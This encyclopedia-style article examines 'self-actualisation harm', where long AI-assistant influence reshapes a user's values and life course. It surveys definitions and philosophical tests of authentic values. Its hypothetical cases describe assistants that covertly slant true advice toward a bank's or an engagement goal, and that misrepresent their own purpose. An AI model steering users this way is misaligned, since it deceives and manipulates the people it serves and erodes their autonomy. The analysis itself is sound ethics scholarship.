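# Self-actualisation harm from persuasive AI: how long influence could alter a person's identity and worldview

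## What is self-actualisation harm?

Self-actualisation harm is a setback to a person's ability to develop and pursue a life they find fulfilling. In AI ethics, the phrase covers setbacks that an AI system causes by influencing a person. The usual case is a conversational system that someone consults for months or years about work, health, money and relationships. The main worry is the combined effect on the person of thousands of small suggestions, each fairly harmless on its own, rather than one piece of bad advice.

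Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, introduced the term to the field in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They studied advanced AI assistants, which are artificial agents that take instructions in ordinary language, then plan and carry out sequences of actions for their users. They expected people to treat assistants as counsellors and companions, and to consult them even when choosing life goals. If that is right, assistants will help shape who their users become, and a list of harms limited to lost money and damaged health would be incomplete.

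### The definition and its parts

In section 9.5 of their report, Gabriel and colleagues list five families of harm that could follow if developers leave an assistant's potential for deception, manipulation and harmful persuasion unchecked. Four are physical and psychological harms, privacy harms, economic harms, and sociocultural and political harms. The fifth is self-actualisation harms, which they define only as harms that "hinder a person's ability to pursue a personally fulfilling life". Their account of how these harms could occur is more specific.

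One way an assistant may cause self-actualisation harm is by manipulating users into subtle changes in behaviour that add up until they lose control over the future course of their lives. In an invented example, a trainee nurse asks an assistant most evenings how to plan her week. It suggests swapping a shift, declining an invitation, and taking an online course instead of going to choir practice. She minds none of this. Two years later she has left nursing, sees few of her old friends, and cannot quite reconstruct when she decided on any of it. Gabriel and colleagues write only that such a change "may be viewed as problematic", and they do not specify whether the view that counts is hers before the change, hers afterwards, or her family's. Whether the change is a harm depends largely on whose view counts (see "When is a change in who someone is a harm?").

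AI systems often try to learn users' preferences to serve them better. If a system keeps optimising, it becomes hard to tell whether it is learning the user's preferences or steering the user towards behaviour that suits its own objective, such as time spent or links clicked. The two look much the same from outside because the system's recommendations and the user's choices grow closer together in both cases.

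Self-actualisation harm can also come from delegation. People who rely heavily on an assistant for decisions may hand important life choices over to it. In doing so, they lose self-trust, the sense that they can run their own affairs, and the habit of exploring what they might want. Gabriel and colleagues think the risk is greater when assistants are "expert sycophants", skilled at agreeing with and flattering the user, or when their output sounds authoritative but isn't trustworthy.

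People can also lose skills. An assistant that supplies quick answers and does tasks for people gives them less reason to develop certain abilities or think critically. Gabriel and colleagues worry that this could weaken people's sense of competence and leave them fewer opportunities to grow.

Gabriel and colleagues also write that assistants could diminish a community's collective self-determination, its power to decide its own direction, by heavily influencing public opinion, shaping public discussion or mediating democratic processes.

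The passage groups the effects of being influenced and the effects of being helped under a single heading. Accumulated steering requires influence, but even an honest tool with no tendency to persuade anyone could cause loss of skill, much as satellite navigation can leave a driver unable to find the way alone. Evidence for one kind of effect is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. The passage is also a forecast, and nearly every claim in it is qualified with "may" or "could", which was reasonable in 2024, when few people had used such systems for long.

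### Where the word comes from

Kurt Goldstein, a neurologist who treated brain-injured German soldiers during and after the First World War, used the term "self-actualisation" in *The Organism* (1934). He noticed that his patients reorganised their lives around what they could still do and avoided situations that exposed what they could not. He concluded that an organism has one basic drive, to realise its capacities as fully as its circumstances allow, and he called this self-actualisation. He applied the term to any living thing at any moment.

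Abraham Maslow, an American psychologist, borrowed the term in "A Theory of Human Motivation" (1943) and narrowed it. He arranged human needs in a rough order: bodily needs such as food, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and finally self-actualisation, the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming. His example was a musician, who must make music to be ultimately at peace. He thought self-actualisation came late and rarely, and reported screening some three thousand college students and finding only one who clearly qualified.

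Carl Rogers, a psychotherapist, stayed closer to Goldstein. He held that everyone has a tendency to grow, and that other people's conditional approval blocks it. A child who receives affection only for being clever or obedient learns to judge experiences by whether they earn approval instead of by how they feel, and the child's self-image stops matching their experience. Of the three accounts, Rogers's bears most directly on AI, because it describes how social influence can slowly lead someone to live by values that are not their own without anyone lying to them.

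Critics have challenged Maslow's account of self-actualisation for decades. Maslow picked people he already admired, among them Lincoln and Einstein, and listed what they had in common, so his description of the self-actualised person seems largely to reflect his own taste. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research on the hierarchy in "Maslow Reconsidered" (1976) and found little clear support for its ordered levels. Geert Hofstede, who compared work values across countries, argued in the 1980s that putting self-actualisation at the top reflected the values of the mid-century American middle class. Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued in "Culture and the Self" (1991) that people in many societies understand themselves mainly through their relations to others, so a theory that treats realising one's inner potential as the highest good describes some people better than others.

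Self-actualisation is also hard to measure. In the Personal Orientation Inventory, which Everett Shostrom developed in the 1960s, people choose one statement from each of 150 pairs. Scott Barry Kaufman published a 30-item scale in 2018, based on ten characteristics that Maslow attributed to self-actualising people. Both rely on self-reports and on a prior view of what a fulfilled person is like.

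The first two criticisms weaken the AI concept less than one might think. Gabriel and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on a hierarchy of needs or a list of exemplary people. It refers to a *personally* fulfilling life, which someone can find in caring for parents or keeping a religious rule as much as in making art. The concept is still individualist, because each person judges their own life, but this individualism is more limited and easier to defend. The measurement criticism applies in full. If psychologists disagree about how to measure self-actualisation, there is no straightforward way to measure how much of it an assistant has taken away.

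### Identity, self-concept, values and worldview

Researchers therefore tend to measure related things, and they use terms loosely. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 human-computer interaction papers on AI and the self, identifies six framings of the self and notes that many of the papers treat the concept vaguely. Four terms need defining before any evidence can be of much use.

*Identity* is a person's lasting sense of who they are, made up of their commitments, roles, values and life story. The trainee nurse's identity might include being a nurse, a daughter and a Catholic, and her account of how she became these things. Psychologists following James Marcia, who began this work in the 1960s, use interviews or questionnaires to assess whether people have explored alternatives in areas such as work and religion and whether they have committed to any. Others, following Dan McAdams,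 ask people to tell their life story and code the story for coherence.

*Self-concept* is narrower and covers the traits and abilities that people ascribe to themselves, such as being patient, shy or bad at statistics. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire on which people rate how well each trait describes them. In some studies, participants instead complete the sentence "I am..." twenty times.

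*Values* are broad goals that guide judgment across many situations, such as security, achievement or care for others. They differ from opinions on single issues. The nurse could, for example, change her mind about a hospital merger without caring any less about patients. Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used measures of values. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and what matters to those people, then rate how similar they are to each person.

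A *worldview* is a connected set of basic beliefs about what the world is like and what matters in it, such as whether the world is safe or dangerous and whether events are meaningful or accidental. Jeremy Clifton and colleagues built the Primals Inventory (2019), which uses 99 items to measure 26 beliefs of this kind.

A change in one of these does not imply a change in the others. For example, a person who rates herself as more outgoing after a month with a chatbot has changed her self-concept, but her identity may not have changed at all. All four measures also rely on self-report, which is a problem here because the person answering the questions is the one whose outlook may have changed.

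### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The other half of the concept is influence. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give the standard definitions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They divide influence, their most general term, into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through irresistible incentives, such as threats to a person's body, while exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. They set aside exploitation and coercion by physical force as largely hypothetical for present AI.

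*Persuasion* shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way they can, at least in theory, resist. *Rational persuasion* appeals to reason, evidence and sound argument. *Manipulation* exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way that diminishes a person's control over their own thinking. *Deception* is manipulation that works by instilling a false belief. Playing on someone's loneliness to keep them talking can be manipulative without being deceptive, and the difference matters a great deal for slow change (see "How does it differ from being deceived?").

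For AI, El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by the output, whereas philosophers often require that a manipulator act intentionally and covertly. This definition of AI manipulation does not depend on whether a language model has intentions. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the user's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client's body in the same session.

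They also distinguish process harms, which come from how the persuasion works, from outcome harms, which come from its results. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, so it does some harm to their autonomy whatever happens next. On their account, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still cause an outcome harm, as when an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat better and the person then develops an eating disorder.

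### Autonomy harm and the case for a second name

El-Sayed and colleagues also map eight kinds of harm that AI persuasion can cause: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy harm. Self-actualisation harm is not among them, which is a little surprising because twelve of the paper's twenty authors also worked on the Gabriel report, published the same year.

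The missing cases fall under *autonomy harm*, which El-Sayed and colleagues define as the potential of AI systems to undermine or restrict a person's ability to make choices informed by reason, facts or other trustworthy information. Their example is an AI system that manipulates users into relying on it more and more for important life choices, such as jobs and partners. They expect people to become ignorant of their own circumstances, to think less well and to lose the inclination to think. Gabriel and colleagues describe nearly the same effects under delegation and loss of skill.

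The nurse's case gives a reason to have the term "self-actualisation harm" as well as "autonomy harm". Suppose the assistant only ever gave her true information and sound reasons, she weighed them each time, and she ended up in a career she finds empty. She could choose on good grounds throughout, so "autonomy harm" does not fit. Unless she has also lost money or fallen ill, nothing else on the map obviously fits either. "Self-actualisation harm" does describe what went wrong, if anything did. One could reply that she made a free choice that turned out badly, as people do after talking to decent careers advisers.

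In the reverse case, the assistant frightens her out of a job that was making her miserable and into one she loves. El-Sayed and colleagues would count this as a process harm to her autonomy. It is hard to find any self-actualisation harm under Gabriel and colleagues' wording, though Rogers might have doubted a contentment produced by somebody else's pressure. Either harm can therefore occur without the other, which is a decent reason to keep separate names for damage to a person's choosing and damage to the life that results. Naming self-actualisation harm separately also draws attention to the right timescale, because nobody can judge the course of a life from a single conversation.

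This definition has drawbacks. El-Sayed and colleagues chose to concentrate on process harms partly because people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a given outcome is bad, and partly because outcomes have so many other causes. Both problems are especially serious for self-actualisation harm. The nurse's friends, pay, health and being in her twenties all contributed to where she ended up. Gabriel and colleagues also use the term for lost self-trust and handed-over decisions, as well as for the life that results. Used this way, it overlaps with autonomy harm, and a careless count of harms would include the same case twice.

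### How catalogues and later research treat it

The closest thing to an official classification is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains. It holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 published frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains (MIT AI Risk Repository, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The database keeps growing, and its *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine further frameworks and about 200 new risk categories.

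Self-actualisation harm falls under subdomain 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", rather than having its own entry among the 24 subdomains. The description of 5.2 includes people "losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory", feeling disempowered and becoming cognitively enfeebled. The delegation route could equally have been placed in subdomain 5.1, which covers overreliance and emotional or material dependence. One level below the subdomains, the idea is a distinct risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of the Gabriel report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), lists "AI assistants hindering users' self-actualisation" separately from manipulation for a developer's benefit and from both kinds of dependence.

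PromptRiskDB's *Self-Actualisation Harms*, a third-party copy of the individual record, lists the cause as an AI system, the timing as after deployment and the intent as "intentional", which in the repository's scheme means an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. That code suits a system that steers people to raise engagement, but it does not suit unplanned drift, and it suits loss of skill even less. The extract in the record omits the passage on skills. Only five of the 42 records that PromptRiskDB shows under subdomain 5.2 are marked intentional, while 18 are marked "unintentional" and 19 "other", the code for risks whose source does not clearly specify intent. Seven of the 42 come from the Gabriel report.

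The term has not caught on much outside the catalogues, but the worry has. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), also from Google, argue that developers train AI systems on what users like in the moment and so miss what long use does to them. Under "identity and agency" they list erosion of self-trust, a self-concept that drifts unnoticed towards the chatbot's traits, and a weaker sense of authorship over one's own life. They put loss of skill under a separate heading, "cognitive capacity", which is tidier than the Gabriel report's arrangement. They also note that people use AI to explore who they are without fear of judgment, and that some come away more confident, so AI can presumably support self-actualisation as well as set it back.

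The review of human-computer interaction papers groups risks under agency and autonomy, identity and authorship, the capacity for relationships, and meaning-making. Its 11 search terms included "self-concept", "selfhood" and "agency", but not "self-actualisation".

The societal version of this harm also has its own term, "gradual disempowerment". Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the policy research organisation RAND, use it in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* and describe it as dangerous because no single change looks catastrophic. They advise organisations and governments to track over time how many humans remain in the groups whose decisions settle matters, and whether those humans still have the expertise to take decisions back.

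## How does it differ from being deceived?

To deceive someone is to give them a false belief. Suppose an assistant falsely tells a violinist that a conservatoire has closed its postgraduate course, so she does not apply. When she finds out, she is furious, and she applies the following year. The falsehood delays her by a year but does not change her ambitions or her way of judging careers, and she uses both to see that something went wrong.

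Slow influence can change a person's ambitions and how they judge things. They may then have no false beliefs and nothing to be furious about, yet be living a life they would once have dreaded.

### The student who gave up music

A hypothetical nineteen-year-old student plays the cello well and half expects to make a living from it. For two years he talks with an assistant several times a week about study and work. When he asks whether to spend the summer on a festival course or a bank internship, the reply opens with what the internship pays. When he asks about modules in orchestration and statistics, the assistant tells him what statistics graduates earn. After a bad rehearsal he asks what else he could do with his degree, and it gives him a clear, accurate account of starting salaries in finance.

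Everything the assistant tells him is true. It never disparages music, and it answers properly when he asks about it, but it always emphasises income. At nineteen he compared careers by asking whether he would want to do the work on an ordinary Tuesday, but by twenty-one he compares them by pay and thinks his younger self was naive. He takes a job at an investment firm and keeps his cello at his parents' house.

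Suppose an auditor checks each of the 900 replies in the log for deception. She finds no false statements, and no reply that would leave a reader with a false belief. The student could pass a test on the pay, hours and prospects of both careers, but how much each of these counts for him has changed. The auditor sees the slant only when she looks at the replies together and finds that 190 of the 200 that compared options led with income. Any one of the 190 is ordinary advice, because pay is a sensible place to start a short answer about an internship.

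El-Sayed and colleagues call selective use of information "cherry-picking" and group it with anchoring and default options, as ways of altering the setting in which people choose. They rate that group as an intermediate risk, below deception. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses selective facts as its example of where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. That seems right for the student, because each reply gives him a real reason and only the selection of reasons is suspect.

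Counting suspicious messages may be a poor way to judge their effect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies in which 10,101 people either discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read slanted information cards. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. This is fairly close to the case of the student's assistant, if a developer had arranged the slant. But each participant had only one conversation, so we cannot infer from the results what two years of conversations would do.

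The log does not contain enough information to tell whether the student was harmed. That depends partly on whether he would have left music anyway, as many good players do at about that age. Comparing him with similar students who used a more balanced assistant, or none, would help answer this. It also depends on whether he later finds his work fulfilling, whether he misses playing, and whether he could still go back. The assistant's slant might have come from a bank that paid for it, or the student might have mentioned his debts in the first week and the assistant took account of them from then on. The source mostly affects whether anyone wronged him, since a setback to his life would be the same size either way. Even if he approves of the result, his approval may not be the right test (see "When is a change in who someone is a harm?").

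### The comparison point by point

| | Deception | Slow change in the person |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A belief about some matter of fact | What the person values, wants or takes themselves to be |
| How long it takes | As little as one sentence | Months or years, in small steps |
| Whether anything false need be said | Yes, or at least something misleading | No |
| Whether the person can find out | Yes, by checking the fact | Only by comparing many conversations, or their past and present selves |
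| Whether consent to each step settles the matter | No, because the consent rested on a false belief | No, because the person never considered where the steps led |
| What would undo it | The truth, and repair of whatever the person did in the meantime | Nothing simple, since the new standards may survive the truth |

The violinist can telephone the conservatoire to check what is true, but a similar call wouldn't help the student, because no single claim was wrong. He could read two years of conversations and count, as the auditor did, but he would have to suspect something first. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that in long interactions, persuasion can happen in small steps that people sometimes cannot notice.

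Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, write that people who learn that someone has manipulated them "feel played", because they look back and realise that they did not understand their own motives. Jones and Bergen contrast this with rational persuasion, after which a person understands how their belief changed and authentically endorses it. The student fits neither description, since he endorses his new outlook without having understood how he came by it. When the auditor shows him her tally, he may well say that he was lucky, because he is judging the influence by standards it helped to produce.

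This makes research difficult. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of real conversations with language models, includes rules for deciding when an AI system has actually distorted someone's values. The transcript must show that the user adopted a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. If the evidence is unclear, the answer defaults to "unknown". These rules sensibly keep researchers from calling contented people victims, but they also exclude anyone who, like the student, changed and was pleased with the change.

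The student's consent also differs from a deceived person's, which is defective because they did not know what they were agreeing to. The student knew what each module and internship involved, and nobody hurried him, but he never decided to become someone who ranks careers by pay. One objection is that hardly anyone makes decisions of that sort, and that parents and teachers shape children's standards all the time without asking. This is a reasonable objection, and it means we can't condemn the assistant merely because the student never agreed to the overall change. Even so, agreeing to each step is not the same as agreeing to that change.

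Susser and colleagues give another reason to care how the student came to choose finance. They imagine a person whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. The person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. Susser and colleagues argue that even well-meant manipulation makes people opaque to themselves. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would choose better, and feels this more strongly about his career. On this view, if the slant was manipulation, the student has lost something even if he is happier in finance.

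Learning about an influence may not remove its effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values (2026)* cites an earlier experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes to social issues even after an explicit warning about the bias. In another experiment, summarised in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with AI suggestions. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias. Both experiments measured opinions on particular issues, so they show only that people can miss an influence and that a warning may not cancel it. A person's standards might be harder to shift, but once they have shifted, it is hard to see what a correction would consist of. A correction would also not restore the student's lost practice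 or missed auditions.

### Where the two overlap

Deception repeated for long enough can change a person as well as their beliefs. If the assistant had falsely told the student every month that orchestras were closing, he might have lost interest in music as well as hope of a job. Telling him the truth at twenty-one would correct his view of orchestras but might do little to revive his interest in music.

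Falsehoods about the user are a more direct case. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manipulates someone into believing they have no friends, which leads to self-harm. They also list gaslighting, which means destabilising another person's sense of reality. Here the false belief is part of how the person sees themselves, so the deception and the damage to self-concept happen together. This can happen without anyone intending it. *AI-Mediated Self* includes stereotyping among its risks to self-perception, because biased outputs can misclassify people and also alter how those people see themselves.

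Falsehoods of this kind can come true. Suppose the assistant tells the student, wrongly, that he lacks the temperament for performing. He believes it, plays in public less, gets more nervous when he does, and within two years the description fits him. A fact-checker who assessed him then could detect the deception only if she knew what he was like when the assistant first said it.

An assistant can also mislead people about itself while telling them the truth about everything else. Gabriel and colleagues describe a fitness assistant that claims to optimise for a user's health but also optimises for engagement. Its advice on running could still be sound. If the student's assistant claimed to be helping him find work he would love, but its developer had tuned it to increase applications to banks, it would have deceived him about its purpose, though not about either career. Checking each of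 its statements about music and finance would not reveal this.

### Dependence, lost skill and delusion

Emotional dependence is one of the effects of long AI use that are easy to confuse with a change in who someone is. Bengio and colleagues report that some users of companion apps have become strongly dependent on them. A widower might feel wretched whenever his companion app is offline and still keep his beliefs, his friends and his plans for the allotment. The music student, by contrast, could delete his assistant tomorrow without missing it, and he would still be in finance. Dependence can lead to self-actualisation harm by crowding out the rest of a person's life or by giving one system a lot of influence over them.

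Loss of skill is harder to separate from self-actualisation harm because Gabriel and colleagues include it in their account, but it seems better to treat it as a possible cause. A driver who depends on satellite navigation has lost only a skill, unless finding the way mattered to the life he wanted. Losing a skill could be serious for someone whose craft is central to her identity. Denton and colleagues note that people who move from making things to overseeing an AI system that makes them can lose skills and become unsure of their professional identity. They also note that a worker who has lost no skill may think less of herself when AI makes specialised knowledge available to everyone. People who keep control of the core ideas when working with AI can still feel that the work is theirs, so the effect on identity seems to depend partly on how they use AI.

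A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence, and in that respect it is closer to deception than to self-actualisation harm. A person may become convinced that a chatbot is conscious, recover after a month, and return to the same values and job. The student, by contrast, has no delusions (for reported cases, see "What has been seen in real conversations?").

### Where manipulation begins

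Even if nobody deceived the student, the assistant may have manipulated him. Bengio and colleagues describe the line between manipulation and rational persuasion as "contentious" in practice, because researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The disagreement matters because a filter strict enough to catch the student's assistant might also catch a good tutor who keeps urging a lazy pupil towards the harder course.

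Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. They treat covertness as essential because people can allow for an influence once they know about it. Nutrition labels are not manipulative, because shoppers can see them and think about them. Putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, since it influences diners without their noticing, though it may still be justified.

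Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, even though his tactic is in plain view. In Klenk's own example, a marketing expert approaching thirty starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

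Klenk also argues that if manipulation had to be successfully hidden, whether a salesman's trick counted as manipulation would depend on whether the customer saw through it. Customers who could have noticed the trick might then seem to be at fault, and governments might prefer educating the public to restraining the people who use such tricks. Part of this argument may not apply to Susser and colleagues, who call *attempted* covertness central and require success only for saying that the manipulation worked. They suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at concealment. This is plausible for some families, but much less so for the baby advertisements, which affect the expert even though she understands the method.

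Klenk acknowledges that if manipulation need not be hidden, it becomes harder to say how it differs from coercion. He defines it by carelessness instead. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for it. A manipulator in this sense can still use excellent reasons. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who argues rationally with voters only because she thinks it will win the election, and who would have used another method if it had worked better. Klenk does not think careless influence is always wrong, and he suspects it is often permissible when parents deal with young children.

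Other writers put more weight on whose interest the influence serves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI (2026)* compares two AI agents that nudge a person to stand up. One responds to vital signs that suggest a health risk, and the other mainly serves an insurer's rules on customer behaviour. The same nudge may be support in the first case and exploitative manipulation in the second. *The Hidden Puppet Master (2026)* presents a taxonomy that first identifies manipulation by hiddenness and exploited vulnerability, and then separately considers whether the influence benefits the user. Gabriel and colleagues add that awareness comes in degrees and that expectations matter. People expect a shop to sell to them but may not expect it of a companion or a therapist.

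Whether the student was manipulated depends on how the slant arose. Suppose a bank secretly paid the developer to favour finance, and the assistant played on the student's worry about debt. Susser and colleagues would call that manipulation. Klenk could too, if the developer chose the emphasis because it produced applicants and did not care whether it helped the student see his reasons. A notice disclosing the payment would not change this on Klenk's account, but it might well on Susser and colleagues' account if the student understood it.

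Suppose instead that nobody wanted the student to go into finance. Earlier users gave high ratings to answers that mentioned salaries, and the software learned from those ratings to mention them. The intention that Susser and colleagues require, or the aim that Klenk requires, is then hard to find unless the software itself counts as an agent, which Klenk considers possible. El-Sayed and colleagues' output-based definition could still apply if the constant emphasis on income exploited a bias and worsened his decisions. In both versions, the student could have read the same 900 replies and taken the same job.

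## When is a change in who someone is a harm?

By twenty-one, the music student judges careers by standards he did not hold at nineteen. Parents, teachers, novels and friends often change what people care about, and some institutions do so deliberately. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems affect preferences, gives examples including Aristotle's view that moral education should train desire through habit, and public health programmes that try to change people's wish to smoke. Few people would say that such a programme harmed an ex-smoker. If the assistant harmed the student, the harm must therefore involve more than the fact that it influenced him.

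Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a value is really a person's own, or whether a change has left someone worse off. AI researchers need one of these tests, whether or not they name it. For example, the rating instructions in *Who's in Charge?* count a change in a user's moral judgments as distortion if an AI system causes it and it doesn't reflect the user's "authentic values". Applying that instruction requires some idea of which values are authentic.

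### Present endorsement

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt compared two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. The unwilling addict wishes his craving did not move him to act, while the willing addict is content with his craving and would want it back if it faded. On Frankfurt's account, the willing addict has made the desire his own because he wants it to move him. Frankfurt later added that a person must identify with a desire wholeheartedly for it to be his own.

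By this test, the student has not been harmed. He wants to be someone who weighs pay heavily, has no wish to be otherwise, and regards the change as an improvement. There is some reason to take him at his word, since a friend who kept telling him that he was really a cellist may well be wrong. The test also identifies some real problems, such as when a woman keeps opening a companion app at two in the morning and hates that she wants to.

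An influence thorough enough to change someone's values can also make them approve of the change. Alfred Mele gives an example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann, a philosopher, works extremely hard because she decided long ago that philosophy mattered most. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests, so their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth values like Ann's. Beth now reflects on her values and wholeheartedly approves of them. If approval is all that counts, Beth governs herself as fully as Ann does, which is hard to believe.

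The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of the "Deferential Wife". She wears what her husband likes, moves to the city where he wants to work, and treats her own friendships as unimportant compared with his wishes. Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems to satisfy Frankfurt's test because she is so unambivalent about her role. One could also require her to examine her approval of that role, but her upbringing may have shaped that examination as much as it shaped the approval. The encyclopedia's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the resulting regress, in which each level of reflection needs a further level to validate it.

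The endorsement test is awkward for AI because influence fails it when clumsy enough to leave people torn between their old and new values, but passes when complete enough to leave no conflict.

Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar account in the 1970s, added a condition he called procedural independence, which requires that manipulation, deception and the like have not interfered with the person's reflection. Beth does not meet this condition, because she was brainwashed. Whether the student meets it depends on whether the slant was manipulation, which remains unsettled. The condition also shifts the test's emphasis from what he approves of now to how he came to approve of it.

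### History

John Christman's 1991 account of autonomy centres on how a person's desires developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Second, their lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection. Third, their reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

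For the student, the result of Christman's test depends on when he considers how his values developed. Suppose that after ten weeks, while he is still nineteen, someone shows him a tally showing that the assistant began nearly every comparison with income. He might well object and tell it to stop, in which case his later values fail the test. If he first sees the tally at twenty-one, he doesn't object, and they pass. The earlier date seems fairer, since people can only resist the development of a desire while it is developing. But using it requires guessing what he would have done at nineteen, and many nineteen-year-olds wouldn't care about the order of points in an answer.

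In later work, Christman replaced resistance with alienation as the test of authenticity. Under this test, a desire is inauthentic if the person, on reflecting critically on how it came about, would judge it negatively or recoil from it emotionally. The test covers people who are appalled when they discover late that something has been influencing them, but not people who are pleased.

Paul Benson objected to Christman's first version by describing a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a great deal of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. Benson argued that the norm is so deeply ingrained that she would probably not have resisted it even if she had watched it take hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* replies on behalf of historical accounts that endorsement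 does not count under conditions that effectively prevent reflection altogether, and that many victims of oppression may live under such conditions. The music student did not live under such conditions, since he had two years to think and the assistant would have discussed Brahms with him for as long as he liked.

Mele's own account in *Autonomous Agents* emphasises bypassing. Roughly, values are not a person's own if someone instilled them by bypassing the person's capacity to control their own mental life, and the person cannot shed them. Brainwashing bypasses that capacity, but the assistant's advice mostly did not, because the student read each reply, thought about it and sometimes ignored it. One could argue that the assistant's selection of points bypassed it, since he never had occasion to consider that selection, but the same is true of his school's choice of books.

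*Autonomy and History* starts from Mele's account and argues that historical tests are too demanding, because many autonomous desires lack the proper origins. It argues that Mikhail Valdman's alternative is also too demanding. On his view, a desire's origins are irrelevant, and people make it their own by deliberately deciding that it is worth keeping and acting on. The objection to Valdman is plausible, since many people love the sea because of childhood holidays, and that love is surely theirs even though they have never deliberated about it.

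### Adaptive preferences

The political theorist Jon Elster studied another suspicious kind of change in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides he does not want them. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, an unconscious process in which people stop wanting what they cannot have because wanting it is uncomfortable. Other writers use the term for preferences that come from lifelong habit. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot.

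The student could still have pursued music when he gave it up, since he played well and the conservatoires were open. He would resemble the fox more closely if two years of salary figures had made a musical career seem impossible and he had then talked himself out of wanting one. Elster observed that preferences formed through sour grapes, unlike those formed through learning, tend to reverse when the option returns. If an orchestra offered the student a salaried post and he left finance within the week, we could reasonably conclude that he had wanted music all along. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because he would refuse whether he had learned something about himself or the assistant had changed him completely.

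Serene Khader thinks, unlike other theorists, that the problem with an adaptive preference is that it fails to lead to a flourishing life. She treats oppressed people as agents who make reasonable choices among the options they have, according to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For example, a woman who eats last and least because her family expects it may have good judgment, but she is still underfed.

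Khader's approach has a practical advantage when applied to AI, because it doesn't require proof that a system tampered with the user's mind. If a companion app's user had stopped seeing friends, sleeping properly or leaving the house, that would count heavily against the app, even if he said he was content. The approach is less useful in the student's case. Having a well-paid job and a cello left at his parents' house is not deprivation, and to call it a loss we would need a fuller account of what makes a life go well.

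### Flourishing and paternalism

Perfectionists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they endorse them. A perfectionist could say that the student is worse off, even though he is happy, because he has given up mastery of an instrument and the company of other players for something less valuable. But if finance turned out to be the better life for him, the same perfectionist would have to say that the assistant had not harmed him.

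People of different faiths and ambitions would disagree about much of what makes a life good, so a full list of those things would be a poor basis for judging AI systems. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes a narrower standard, based on Amartya Sen's and Martha Nussbaum's work on capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. It distinguishes flourishing from satisfying a preference that a system has induced. Its standard is whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their aims, and have some part in governing the systems that structure their choices.

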